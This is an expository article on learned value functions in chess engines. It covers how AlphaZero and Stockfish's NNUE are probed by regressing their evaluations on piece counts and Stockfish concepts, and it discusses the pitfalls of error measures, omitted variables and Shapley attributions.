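# Probing learned value functions: what chess networks show about the outcomes an agent expects

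## What a value function predicts, and how chess networks learn one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting and receiving rewards. A value function estimates the total future reward the agent can expect from a given state. A chess program's judgment that White is better is one such estimate. The estimate summarizes what the agent has learned about where a situation leads, so researchers examine it to find out which features of the situation the agent encodes and which futures it expects. Much of this work uses chess, where researchers can compare their findings with the rules and a long tradition of human theory.

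### Return, policy and value

At each step $t$ an agent observes a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It then receives a number $r_{t+1}$, the reward, and the environment passes to a new state. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses: $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

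$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for about 35 per cent of its face value. With $\gamma = 1$ the delay makes no difference. The value function of a policy is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows the policy from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

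*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the same letters, as do most textbooks. The superscript is easy to overlook, but it matters because a state has a value only relative to a policy, a way of playing on from that state. The same state can have a high value under one policy and a low value under another. A state that gives no reward now can still have a high value because of the rewards that tend to follow it. The definition implies the Bellman equation, which relates the values of neighbouring states: the value of a state is the average, over what may happen next, of the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state.

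Chess simplifies all this. No move earns anything until the game ends, and then the player receives a result $z$ of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Without discounting, the return from any position is just $z$, and its expectation is

$$V(s) = 1 \cdot P(\text{win}) + 0 \cdot P(\text{draw}) - 1 \cdot P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss}).$$

A player who wins half the games from some position, draws 30 per cent and loses 20 per cent has a value of 0.3 there. In tournament scoring, where a draw earns half a point, that player's expected score is $(1 + 0.3)/2$, or 65 per cent. A value of 0 can mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing, because a single number can't distinguish the two. In chess, the value depends on both players' policies. An endgame that White can win only with forty exact moves may have a value for White near 1 between two strong engines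 and near 0 between two beginners.

### AlphaZero

A chess program cannot compute $V(s)$ exactly for most positions, so it uses an approximation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced the best-known learned approximation as part of AlphaZero, a program built at the AI laboratory DeepMind. AlphaZero uses a single neural network, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, with parameters $\theta$. Given a position $s$, the network returns a vector $\mathbf{p}$, which holds a probability for each possible move, and a number $v$, the value output, which estimates the expected result.

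The input is a stack of 119 boards of 8 by 8 squares. The current position and the seven before it get fourteen boards each. Twelve of these mark where each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand, and two record repetitions. The remaining seven boards give the colour to move, the castling rights, the move count and the count towards the fifty-move draw rule. The programmers orient the boards towards the player to move, so a positive value always favours that player. Nothing in the input assigns a worth to a piece or marks a king as exposed.

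*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes how the input then passes through a shared torso of 20 blocks. Each block applies two layers of small filters that combine information from neighbouring squares, then adds the result to the block's input. The network's activations after each block are 256 numbers per square, 16,384 in total. Two "heads" take the last block's activations as input. The policy head produces probabilities for 4,672 encoded moves. Most of these moves are illegal in any given position and are masked out. The value head produces $v$. Because the heads share the torso, a feature it computes for choosing moves is also available for judging the position.

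Training starts from random parameters and runs in a loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation steps through possible continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability from the policy head, a high average value so far and few previous visits. The visit counts give a new set of move probabilities $\pi$, and the program picks its move from these.
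2. The rules of chess settle the result $z$ of the finished game.
3. Gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss $l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. The first term pulls the value output towards the game's result, the second pulls the policy output towards the search's probabilities, and the third keeps the parameters small.
4. The updated network plays the next games.

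The squared error makes $v$ an expected value. Suppose the network trains on many games that pass through similar positions. The average of $(z - v)^2$ over those games has the derivative $2(v - \mathbb{E}[z])$, which is zero exactly when $v$ equals the mean result. A single label is crude because every position from a lost game is labelled −1, including those from before the losing blunder. Such labels must be averaged over very many games to give a judgement of the position. AlphaZero's chess training used 44 million games, in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each.

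The training games come from the network playing itself with search, with some randomness added for variety, so $v$ estimates the result when two copies of that combination play on. It does not estimate how the policy head would do alone, or how two humans would do. The labels are also slightly circular, because the network's own value estimate can end a game and so determine its label. In 80 per cent of the games in McGrath and colleagues' training run, the program resigned if the value gave an expected score of 5 per cent or less ($v \le -0.9$). The other 20 per cent had no resignation rule and ran to the end.

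Earlier programs had also learned to evaluate positions, but from inputs that people had prepared. NeuroChess, for example, used 175 hand-made features and won 13 per cent of its games against GnuChess. AlphaZero was much stronger. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in December 2018, reported a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a free engine that had won the 2016 computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It searched about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched about 60 million. A program that searches a thousandth as many positions depends heavily on how well it judges each one, which is a reason to think there is real chess knowledge to find in the network.

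### Stockfish's two evaluation functions

The version of Stockfish in that match evaluated positions with a formula written by people. It computed a list of features $\phi(s)$, multiplied each by a weight and added the products, $v(s,w) = \phi(s)^{\top} w$. Its programmers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) groups the terms of a later version as follows.

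| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | The pieces on the board, by type and location |
| Imbalance | Particular combinations of pieces, above all the pair of bishops |
| Winnable | A reduction for endgames that are hard to win despite an advantage |
| Passed pawns | The chance that pawns will promote |
| Mobility | The number of safe squares to which the pieces can move |
| Space | The secure squares in the centre |
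| King safety | Threats against the king |
| Threats | Other threats, such as attacks on weak squares |
| Pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens | How well each piece stands: a knight on a central outpost gains, an isolated pawn loses |

Stockfish calculated each term of its evaluation once for the middlegame and once for the endgame, then blended the two values according to the material left on the board. Anyone could print the terms to see why it scored a position in White's favor.

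In August 2020 the developers added a second evaluation, a small neural network of a type called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). Yu Nasu had invented this type in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *Chess AI* (2021) describes its early form as having four layers, with yes-or-no inputs for the positions of the pieces relative to the kings. One move changes few of these inputs, so the program can update the first layer instead of recomputing it, which makes the network fast on an ordinary processor. AlphaZero's kind of network needs a powerful graphics card to reach an acceptable speed, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). In the first of two large tests in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the version with the network won 24,193 games against the hand-written evaluation, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale,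 which converts rating differences into expected scores.

AlphaZero's value output learned from the results of games, while the first NNUE networks learned to reproduce Stockfish's own scores for millions of positions. Those scores came from searches of moderate depth that used the hand-written formula to evaluate the positions where they stopped. By July 2023 the hand-written evaluation made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code but contributed almost nothing to its strength, according to the developers' note in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023). Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. For version 19, which VandeVondele (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*, dates to 5 September 2026, the Stockfish team trained on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. A current Stockfish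 network is therefore a compact imitation of another network's values, and findings about the NNUE of 2020 may not hold for it.

### Material, centipawns and search

The oldest yardstick for a chess position is the material balance, the difference between the two sides' pieces. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight as 3, a bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9:

$$M = \Delta\text{pawns} + 3\,\Delta\text{knights} + 3\,\Delta\text{bishops} + 5\,\Delta\text{rooks} + 9\,\Delta\text{queens}$$

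Each $\Delta$ is White's count of a piece type minus Black's. If White has an extra rook and Black has an extra bishop and pawn, White leads by 5 − 3 − 1 = 1. The king has no weight, since its loss ends the game. Human players use these weights by convention, and the weights that best fit a network's value output may differ.

Engines traditionally report their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The unit lost its fixed meaning when Stockfish's evaluation stopped being a sum that included a pawn's value. According to the note in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), a 50 per cent chance of winning in self-play under the developers' test conditions corresponded to a score of 113 centipawns in June 2020, before the network was introduced, and 167 in July 2022. The developers then redefined the unit. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, an advantage of 1.0 pawn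 means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. If nearly all the other games are draws, that is about 0.5 on AlphaZero's scale. A modern "+1.00" therefore describes White's chance of winning, and White can have that score with level material.

Any such number may come from the position alone or from a search. A static evaluation scores the position without trying any later moves. Suppose White's queen has just taken a knight that a pawn protects. A static count of material has White three points ahead, but one move later the pawn takes the queen and White is six points behind. The designers of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation trusted it only in "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks pending, so they had Stockfish play out the captures first. The main search tries moves, replies and replies to the replies, applies the static evaluation at the end of each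 line once the captures have been played out, and works backwards assuming that each side picks its best option. AlphaZero's search instead averages the network's values for the positions it explores after a move. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because its errors tend to cancel, whereas a search for the best line can carry the largest error into the final evaluation.

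The static evaluation is the right number for studying what a network has learned, because a score after search also reflects calculation that the search program performs from the rules. Chess engines normally show players the score after search, so the displayed evaluations are poor evidence about the network alone.

### Chess as a test case

In this research, a concept is a feature that people define and can compute from a state, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. A surrogate model is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of concepts, that researchers fit to reproduce a network's output. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's internal activations.

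All three need concepts with known values, and chess already has many. McGrath and colleagues took the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and added 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. A program can label a hundred thousand positions with any of these without a human judge. Some labels, such as whether a side has both bishops, are facts about the board, but the "king safety" label comes from a formula that Stockfish's programmers chose. A network could track the danger to a king very well without matching that formula.

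Results are just as definite, because the rules decide who has won. For positions with up to six or seven pieces, exhaustive tables also give the outcome under perfect play. A researcher can therefore compare a value output with the perfect-play outcome in these simple endgames, and with the results of actual games in other positions. These are different standards, and AlphaZero is trained to predict the results of actual games.

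The last advantage is that AlphaZero trained without human games. A network trained on human games might encode human ideas merely because its data contain them. If AlphaZero's activations or values line up with mobility or king safety, the game itself must have made those features useful. The same inference doesn't hold for the early NNUE networks, which were trained to copy scores that already took mobility and king safety into account.

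## Recovering piece values by regression on the value output

AlphaZero's input does not include piece values, but its value output must depend on the pieces, because a side that is a queen down usually loses. Researchers can measure that dependence with regression, by counting the pieces in many positions and finding the weights that best predict the value output from the counts. McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero in 2021 and found weights close to the piece values that beginners learn.

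### Fitting a formula to AlphaZero's output

Their surrogate model has five inputs, the differences $d$ between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, counted from the point of view of the player to move:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b)$$

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It leaves small numbers almost unchanged and moves large ones close to −1 or 1. AlphaZero's value head also ends in tanh, so the formula in effect fits a weighted piece count to the raw score that the value head computes before applying tanh.

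Suppose a pawn has a weight of 0.2 and the other pieces have their conventional values relative to it. An extra rook then gives tanh(1.0) = 0.76, an extra queen gives tanh(1.8) = 0.95, and both together give tanh(2.8) = 0.99. The rook raises the output a lot in a level position but very little when the player already has an extra queen. A plain weighted sum would give the rook the same effect in both cases.

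The fit works as follows:

1. The researchers took 100,000 positions for fitting and 30,000 for testing from an archive of human games. They kept only positions in which the two sides had unequal numbers of at least one piece type. When all the counts are equal, every $d$ is zero and the formula returns $\tanh(b)$ whatever the weights are.
2. They ran the network on each position, without search, and recorded the value output $v$.
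3. They chose the weights and the constant $b$ that made the average absolute error $|\hat v - v|$ as small as possible. AlphaZero's own parameters stayed fixed.
4. They divided each weight by the pawn's, so that a pawn counts as 1.

McGrath and colleagues repeated the fit on networks saved at many points during training, in three runs that began from different random parameters. The piece values converged towards the conventional ones after about 128,000 of the 1 million training steps. The networks became able to evaluate material usefully before then. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied games between saved versions before seeing the other results. He judged that the version from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely and lost it in exchanges, while the version from step 32,000 evaluated it well. The later version won all 100 games between the two.

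Dividing by the pawn's weight puts the numbers in familiar pawn units, but it discards their absolute size, so they no longer show how much a pawn affects the expected result. It also makes every figure depend on the pawn's weight, the smallest of the five. If the queen's weight is 1.8, lowering the pawn's weight from 0.20 to 0.18 raises the queen's value from 9 pawns to 10.

### Absolute and squared error

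Squared error is the usual choice in regression, and AlphaZero's training uses it for the value output. But McGrath and colleagues chose absolute error because squared error systematically underestimated the piece weights. A likely cause is positions in the middle of an exchange, where one side is ahead only until the opponent recaptures.

The piece values recovered by regression can depend on which error is minimized, even when the network's outputs are identical. In an example with ten positions where the player to move is a queen ahead, the value output is 0.95 in the eight where the lead is real and 0 in the two where the opponent is sure to win a queen back. Squared error is smallest at the mean, 0.76, and absolute error is smallest at the median, 0.95. Undoing the tanh turns these into queen weights of 1.00 and 1.83. For ten positions with an extra pawn, eight with an output of 0.2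 and two with an output of 0, the same steps give pawn weights of 0.16 and 0.20. The queen is therefore worth 6.2 pawns under squared error and 9.0 under absolute error. Dividing by the pawn's weight doesn't cancel the distortion, because the flattening of tanh makes it larger for the queen than for the pawn.

Calling a weight an underestimate requires a correct weight to compare it with, and the obvious candidate is the conventional scale. If that was the standard, the choice of error measure built in some of the agreement with convention. The results for Stockfish's network in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* are somewhat reassuring, because both measures gave piece values close to the textbook ones, and those from squared error were only slightly lower.

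### Regression on the results of games

A year earlier, in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had AlphaZero play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. They fitted the same tanh formula to the results $z$ of those games by squared error, without using AlphaZero's value output. The fit gave 1 for a pawn, 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

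A little algebra shows how the two fits are related. Let $V(s)$ be the true expected result from position $s$ when AlphaZero plays both sides in this way. Since $z$ averages to $V(s)$, the expected error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z - \hat v)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(z - V)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(V - \hat v)^2\big]$$

The weights affect only the last term, so fitting them to results amounts to fitting them to the true expected result $V$. McGrath and colleagues instead fitted the network's estimate of it, $v$, which can give different piece values wherever the network is wrong. For example, regression on a network's outputs might value a queen at about 12 pawns, while regression on the results of its games gives about 9.5. The value from the outputs is the one needed to study what the network has learned, though a player deciding which trades to make should prefer the value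 from the results.

The two studies also used different error measures, and one took its positions from human games while the other used AlphaZero's own games. Absolute error would have worked badly for Tomašev and colleagues, because minimising it fits the median result. If a player with an extra pawn wins 40 per cent of games, draws 55 per cent and loses 5 per cent, the median is a draw, and the pawn appears to be worth nothing.

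The most persuasive results are for games that had no traditional piece values. Tomašev and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each of nine altered sets of rules and repeated the regression. When pawns could also step sideways, a knight fell to 1.8 pawns, a bishop to 1.98, a rook to 2.99 and a queen to 5.92. AlphaZero often exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns in these games. Abolishing castling, which doesn't change how the pieces otherwise move, gave values close to the traditional ones, at 2.97, 3.13, 5.02 and 9.49. The estimates therefore depend on the rules of the game and are not always near 3-3-5-9. The researchers still warn against treating their figures as a gold standard, partly because AlphaZero's games are longer and less varied than human ones.

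### Human games and the choice of positions

Regression on game results doesn't need an engine. *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (Pav, 2025) applies it to about four million human games played in 2013 and 2014 on Lichess, a free chess site. The paper uses logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of winning as a weighted sum of the piece differences. This is the same curve as the tanh formula in different units, because if $p = (1+v)/2$ is the expected score, then $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2\,\text{artanh}(v)$.

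The weights are in Elo points, which preserves their absolute size. An extra pawn is worth 67.6 points and an extra queen 650. Against an equally rated opponent, ignoring colour and whose turn it is, these advantages give expected scores of about 60 and 98 per cent. A knight is worth 2.9 pawns, a bishop 3.2, a rook 4.6 and a queen 9.6.

These figures exclude every position in which the next move was a capture. Including those positions lowers the queen's value to 8.0 pawns and the knight's to 2.4, so the problem of half-finished exchanges also distorts estimates from real data. Further excluding positions with a capture on the move after next made little difference.

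| Results used | Positions | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero against itself (Tomašev and colleagues) | From one-second games | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Human games (Pav) | All sampled positions | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| Human games (Pav) | No capture on the next move | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Stockfish against itself (Pav) | Games begun with pieces missing | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 |

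For the last row, Pav removed pieces from the starting position and had two copies of Stockfish 17.1 play from there with a shallow search. The queen's value of 4.9 pawns surprised Pav, who does not explain it.

Sampling error is a small part of the uncertainty in these estimates. Pav's 95 per cent interval for the queen runs from about 645 to 653 rating points, but the estimate is 479 when the fit includes imminent captures. Pav calls the intervals somewhat misleading for this reason. Similarly, McGrath and colleagues' error bars for AlphaZero show how much the piece values vary between training runs, but not how much they would vary under a different rule for selecting positions.

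Human results also depend on the players' skill. A stronger player is more likely to win both a piece and the game, so part of the effect of skill can end up in the piece's weight. Pav therefore added the difference in ratings to the formula. Ratings measure skill imprecisely. To correct for this, Pav added more noise to them in steps, recorded how the weights changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction raised the rating coefficient from 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would be perfect calibration, but changed the queen's weight by less than 1 per cent.

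The players' skill does not directly affect AlphaZero's value output, because the network receives the board and not their ratings. Skill can still affect the regression through the sample, because McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games, and good players rarely give up a piece without getting something for it.

### How the values shift during the game

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* describes a regression on the evaluations of Stockfish's network, like the one McGrath and colleagues ran for AlphaZero. The researchers ran Stockfish 14.1 on 100,000 positions and fitted a weighted sum to the evaluations. The piece values recovered from the network were slightly below the textbook figures, while those from Stockfish's hand-written formula were slightly above, especially for the queen. Agreement with the textbook means less here than it does for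 AlphaZero, because Stockfish's first networks were trained on that formula's scores.

When the positions were split by phase, the gap in value between a pawn and the other pieces narrowed in both evaluations as the game went on. The authors suggest that pawns matter more in the endgame, where a single extra pawn is often decisive.

Pav found the same trend in human results. Between the tenth and twentieth half-moves of a game, a queen was worth about 17 pawns, not counting the bonus for a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop from promoting). Between the ninetieth and hundredth, it was worth about 8.5. The ratio fell because the pawn's weight quadrupled over that span while the queen's only doubled. A sample with many endgames will therefore give a lower queen value in pawns than one with many openings, even from the same network.

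Averaging over squares hides just as much variation in a piece's value. In *On The Value of Chess Squares*, Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict Stockfish's evaluations of grandmaster positions from a piece's colour, type and square. In the network's estimates, knights were weakest in the corners, and pawns gained value after crossing the fourth rank. *PAWN* (2026) separates a piece's general value, its average worth over all positions, from its relative value in one position. Regression on piece counts estimates the general value. One way to estimate the relative value is to remove the piece from the position and compare the value outputs with and without it.

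### When the formula omits a feature

A regression can also give a feature the wrong weight because another feature is missing from the formula. Suppose a network computes this score before squashing:

$$\text{score} = 0.2 \times \text{pawns} + 0.1 \times \text{activity}$$

Here "pawns" is the lead in pawns, and "activity" is some measure of how freely one side's pieces move compared with the other's. Suppose also that the side a pawn up is typically one unit less active, which is plausible in human games because players often sacrifice a pawn to free their pieces. In such a sample, each extra pawn adds 0.2 directly, but the activity loss that comes with it subtracts 0.1. A fit on pawns alone therefore gives a weight of 0.1, half the true value.

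For an ordinary linear fit to the score before squashing, the general rule is

$$w_{\text{fitted}} = w_{\text{pawn}} + w_{\text{activity}} \times \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the average change in activity that goes with one extra pawn in the sample, −1 in this case. The network fixes the two weights, but the researcher's choice of positions fixes $\delta$. If someone deleted pawns at random instead of taking positions from games, and the deletions left average activity unchanged, $\delta$ would be 0 and the fit would return the correct 0.2. In a sample where the side with more pawns was also the more active one, the fit would exaggerate the pawn's weight.

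When the researcher divides each piece's weight by the pawn's weight, an error in the pawn's weight changes the value of every other piece. If a knight's true weight is 0.6 and the fit recovers it correctly, the knight should be worth 3 pawns, but a fitted pawn weight of 0.1 instead of 0.2 makes it worth 6.

Testing on new positions does not expose the mistake. If activity always fell by exactly one unit per extra pawn, the formula with pawns alone would predict every output perfectly, even on the test positions. Adding activity to the formula wouldn't help then, because regression cannot separate the effects of two features that always change together. Adding it does help when activity varies among positions with the same pawn count, which is one reason to fit broader concepts such as mobility and king safety alongside material.

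Pav's data contain a mild case of the same effect. When Pav added terms for passed pawns and refit the same games, the weight of an ordinary pawn fell from 67.6 to 56.1 rating points, because some of the weight first assigned to all pawns belonged to passed pawns. The knight's weight stayed at 195, so its value rose from 2.9 pawns to 3.5. The queen's value rose from 9.6 pawns to 11.7, almost entirely because the pawn's weight fell.

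### Piece values without a material count

Even a formula that omits nothing important describes only how the output varies with the piece counts, not what the network computes to produce it. Suppose a network ignores material and adds up the squares each side's pieces can reach. Pav gives the averages on an empty board, a calculation nineteenth-century writers already knew: 5.25 squares for a knight, 8.75 for a bishop, 14 for a rook and 22.75 for a queen, with 1.75 assigned to a pawn. Dividing by the pawn's figure gives values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. On a crowded board, the bishops, rooks and queens would lose many of their squares, and their values would fall towards the usual ones. A regression on this network's output would give sensible-looking piece values, with the queen worth the most, although no part of the network counts pieces.

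The regression on AlphaZero shows that, in positions from human games with unequal material, the value output rises on average with each extra piece, in roughly the proportions that players have long taught. McGrath and colleagues caution that methods of this kind show correlation and not causation. The same weights could come from a material count, from mobility, or from a mixture of many features that accompany extra pieces.

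Stockfish 14.1 provides better evidence for something like a material count, but that evidence comes from the network's design. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* describes a connection that carries values for pieces on particular squares to the output through a single linear layer, so part of Stockfish's score is literally a sum over the pieces on the board. AlphaZero's value head has no such direct connection, and its piece values alone cannot show whether the layers beneath it learned to compute an equivalent sum.

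## Explaining evaluations with king safety, mobility and other concepts

Piece counts leave out much of what chess players talk about, such as whether a king is exposed or a rook has useful squares to move to. Researchers have included such features in surrogate models by using the terms of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation.

### From piece counts to broader concepts

McGrath and colleagues replaced the five piece differences in their formula for AlphaZero with six terms from Stockfish 8: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. Each term compares the two sides. The new formula is

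$$\hat v = \tanh\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{6} w_j\,\frac{c_j(s)}{\sigma_j} + b\Big),$$

where $c_j(s)$ is the score of concept $j$ in position $s$, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that score, a measure of how much it varies between positions.

Dividing by $\sigma_j$ makes the weights comparable. Suppose the material score typically varies by 300 points and the space score by 20. With the same weight per point, material would affect the output fifteen times as much. After the division, $w_j$ is the change in the score before tanh when concept $j$ rises by one standard deviation. As with piece values, the weight depends on the sample as well as the network. King safety varies little in a sample of quiet endgames, so its standardised weight would be small there even if the network responded strongly to each point.

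McGrath and colleagues again fitted the formula to versions of AlphaZero saved throughout training. Material began to predict the value output after about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to do so after about 32,000. Space became predictive late and kept a low weight. Imbalance received a small negative weight and contributed almost nothing. Stockfish's imbalance term includes a bonus for the bishop pair, but the negative weight is weak evidence that AlphaZero counts the pair as a disadvantage, because imbalance overlaps with material and a regression can shift weight between overlapping terms.

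Kramnik's reading of the games suggests a similar order of learning. In Kramnik's view, the version from step 64,000 was better than the one from step 32,000 mainly because it understood king safety better. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. The version from step 128,000 was better still at telling which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted sacrificed material, defended, and won with the extra pieces.

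This order may partly reflect the games the network trained on. Early in training, neither side could carry out an attack, so an exposed king may have had little effect on the results, whereas an extra queen helps even a weak player. A low weight for king safety could therefore have been roughly correct at that stage.

### How much the concepts explain in Stockfish

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* also uses regression to study broader concepts, with the same 100,000 positions as for the piece values, taken from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero. For each position, Pálsson and Björnsson recorded Stockfish 14.1's two static evaluations and all thirteen terms of the hand-written formula. They then fitted a weighted sum of the terms to the network's evaluation.

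They measured the fit by $r^2$, the share of the variance that the formula explains:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (v_n - \hat v_n)^2}{\sum_n (v_n - \bar v)^2}$$

Here $v_n$ is the network's evaluation of position $n$, $\hat v_n$ is the formula's prediction and $\bar v$ is the average evaluation. A perfect formula scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The hand-written evaluation is the sum of its own terms, so the fit is perfect by construction. The same terms explained less than half of the variance in the network's evaluations.

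Even an $r^2$ of 0.5 is a loose fit, because the typical error is still $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71 per cent, of what it would be if the formula ignored the position. The network always gives the same output for the same position, so none of this error is random noise. It must come from features outside the thirteen terms, or from ways of combining features that a weighted sum cannot express. For example, the network might give mobility more weight when the enemy king is exposed.

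### Shapley values

Dividing the explained variance among concepts is difficult when the concepts overlap. Suppose material alone gives an $r^2$ of 0.40, king safety alone gives 0.10, and both together give 0.44. King safety adds 0.10 if it enters the formula first but only 0.04 if it enters after material. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is the average of a concept's contribution over all possible orders. King safety gets $(0.10 + 0.04)/2 = 0.07$ and material gets $(0.40 + 0.34)/2 = 0.37$, which add up to 0.44. In general,

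$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \Big[r^2(\text{earlier concepts and } j) - r^2(\text{earlier concepts})\Big],$$

where $m$ is the number of concepts. Thirteen concepts have about 6.2 billion orders, and Pálsson and Björnsson estimated the averages by sampling. The table gives their results, with the five terms for individual piece types added together. The middle column divides each of the network's values by their total.

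| Concept | Network | Share of network total | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 55.0% | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 25.0% | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 7.3% | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 5.3% | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 3.1% | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 2.5% | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.3% | 0.008 |
| Pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens | 0.007 | 0.9% | 0.018 |
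| Total | 0.749 | 100% | 1.000 |

The network's Shapley values add up to 0.75, but they should add up to the $r^2$ of the complete formula, which is below 0.5 according to the paper's text. The paper does not explain the difference. On either figure, the thirteen terms leave at least a quarter of the variance unexplained.

If the proportions are right, they also change one of the paper's conclusions. Material accounts for 55 per cent of what the terms explain in the network and 57 per cent in the hand-written function. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material, since 0.412 is less than 0.573, but most of that drop occurs because the terms fit the network less well overall. The poorer fit can't account for the fall in king safety's share from 8.6 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

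A Shapley value also differs from a regression weight. A weight measures the effect of a concept with the others held fixed, while a Shapley value also includes part of the information that concepts share. The "winnable" term, for example, has a lower weight in the formula fitted to the network than in the hand-written evaluation, but a higher Shapley value. This term scales down a score built from other terms, so it probably shares a lot of information with them.

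### Does the network neglect king safety?

Stockfish's king-safety term combines weak squares, the pawns sheltering the king and the opponent's attacking pieces. Its low share may mean that the network gives little weight to danger to the king, or that it assesses that danger differently. McGrath and colleagues describe the same ambiguity when decoding threats from AlphaZero's activations. A poor match could mean that the network does not compute the threats, or that it weights them differently from Stockfish.

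A network could assess king safety well and still get a low score. Suppose the formula flags 20 positions out of 100 as dangerous, but only two of the attacks work, and the network identifies exactly those two. The correlation between the formula's flags and the network's is 0.29, so the formula explains only 8 per cent of the variance in the network's assessments ($r^2 = 0.08$), even though the network is right about all 100 positions.

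Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions in which the two evaluations gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. The network evaluated several kinds of threat better, including forks (attacks by one piece on two others), mating attacks and pawns that could promote. The hand-written formula often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network evaluated such attacks more realistically.

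These examples favour the view that the network assesses king safety differently, which is also the paper's conclusion. A network that ignored the king could hardly distinguish sound attacks from harmless ones. But the inspection was qualitative and covered only positions with extreme disagreement, so it gives no estimate of how often the network is right. The AlphaZero regression doesn't settle the question for Stockfish either, because it used an older version of the king-safety formula and positions from human games, and it measured weights instead of shares of variance.

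The network detected these threats without search, although some would take several moves to carry out. It could have done this without representing those moves. A knight that attacks a king and a queen is visible on the current board, and a network trained on scores that reflect later play can learn that this pattern usually leads to the loss of the queen. McGrath and colleagues had found similar tactical abilities in AlphaZero, which learns to choose moves and evaluate positions at the same time. Stockfish's network only evaluates positions, so Pálsson and Björnsson argue that a network can learn such tactics without also learning to choose moves.

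Forks may also account for some of the unexplained variance. When material is level and a knight forks the king and queen, the material term is still zero, but the network's evaluation may already reflect the expected loss of the queen. The weighted sum would then have a large error.

In a separate regression, Pálsson and Björnsson replaced the broad terms with piece counts and yes-or-no facts about the board. These narrower features are easier to interpret. Other things being equal, the network's evaluation was higher for a side that had both bishops, connected rooks or control of an open file, or whose opponent had doubled pawns.

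### Two vocabularies with the same fit

A perfect fit would still leave open which concepts the network uses. Suppose a network's evaluation is exactly $2M + K$, where $M$ is the lead in material and $K$ the lead in king safety, both in standardised units. One researcher fits $M$ and $K$, recovers the weights 2 and 1, and concludes that the network cares twice as much about material. Another researcher uses different concepts:

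$$A = M + K, \qquad B = M - K$$

$A$ measures overall soundness. $B$ is high when a side has won material at the expense of its king, so it could be called greed. The second researcher finds the weights 1.5 and 0.5, because

$$1.5A + 0.5B = 1.5M + 1.5K + 0.5M - 0.5K = 2M + K.$$

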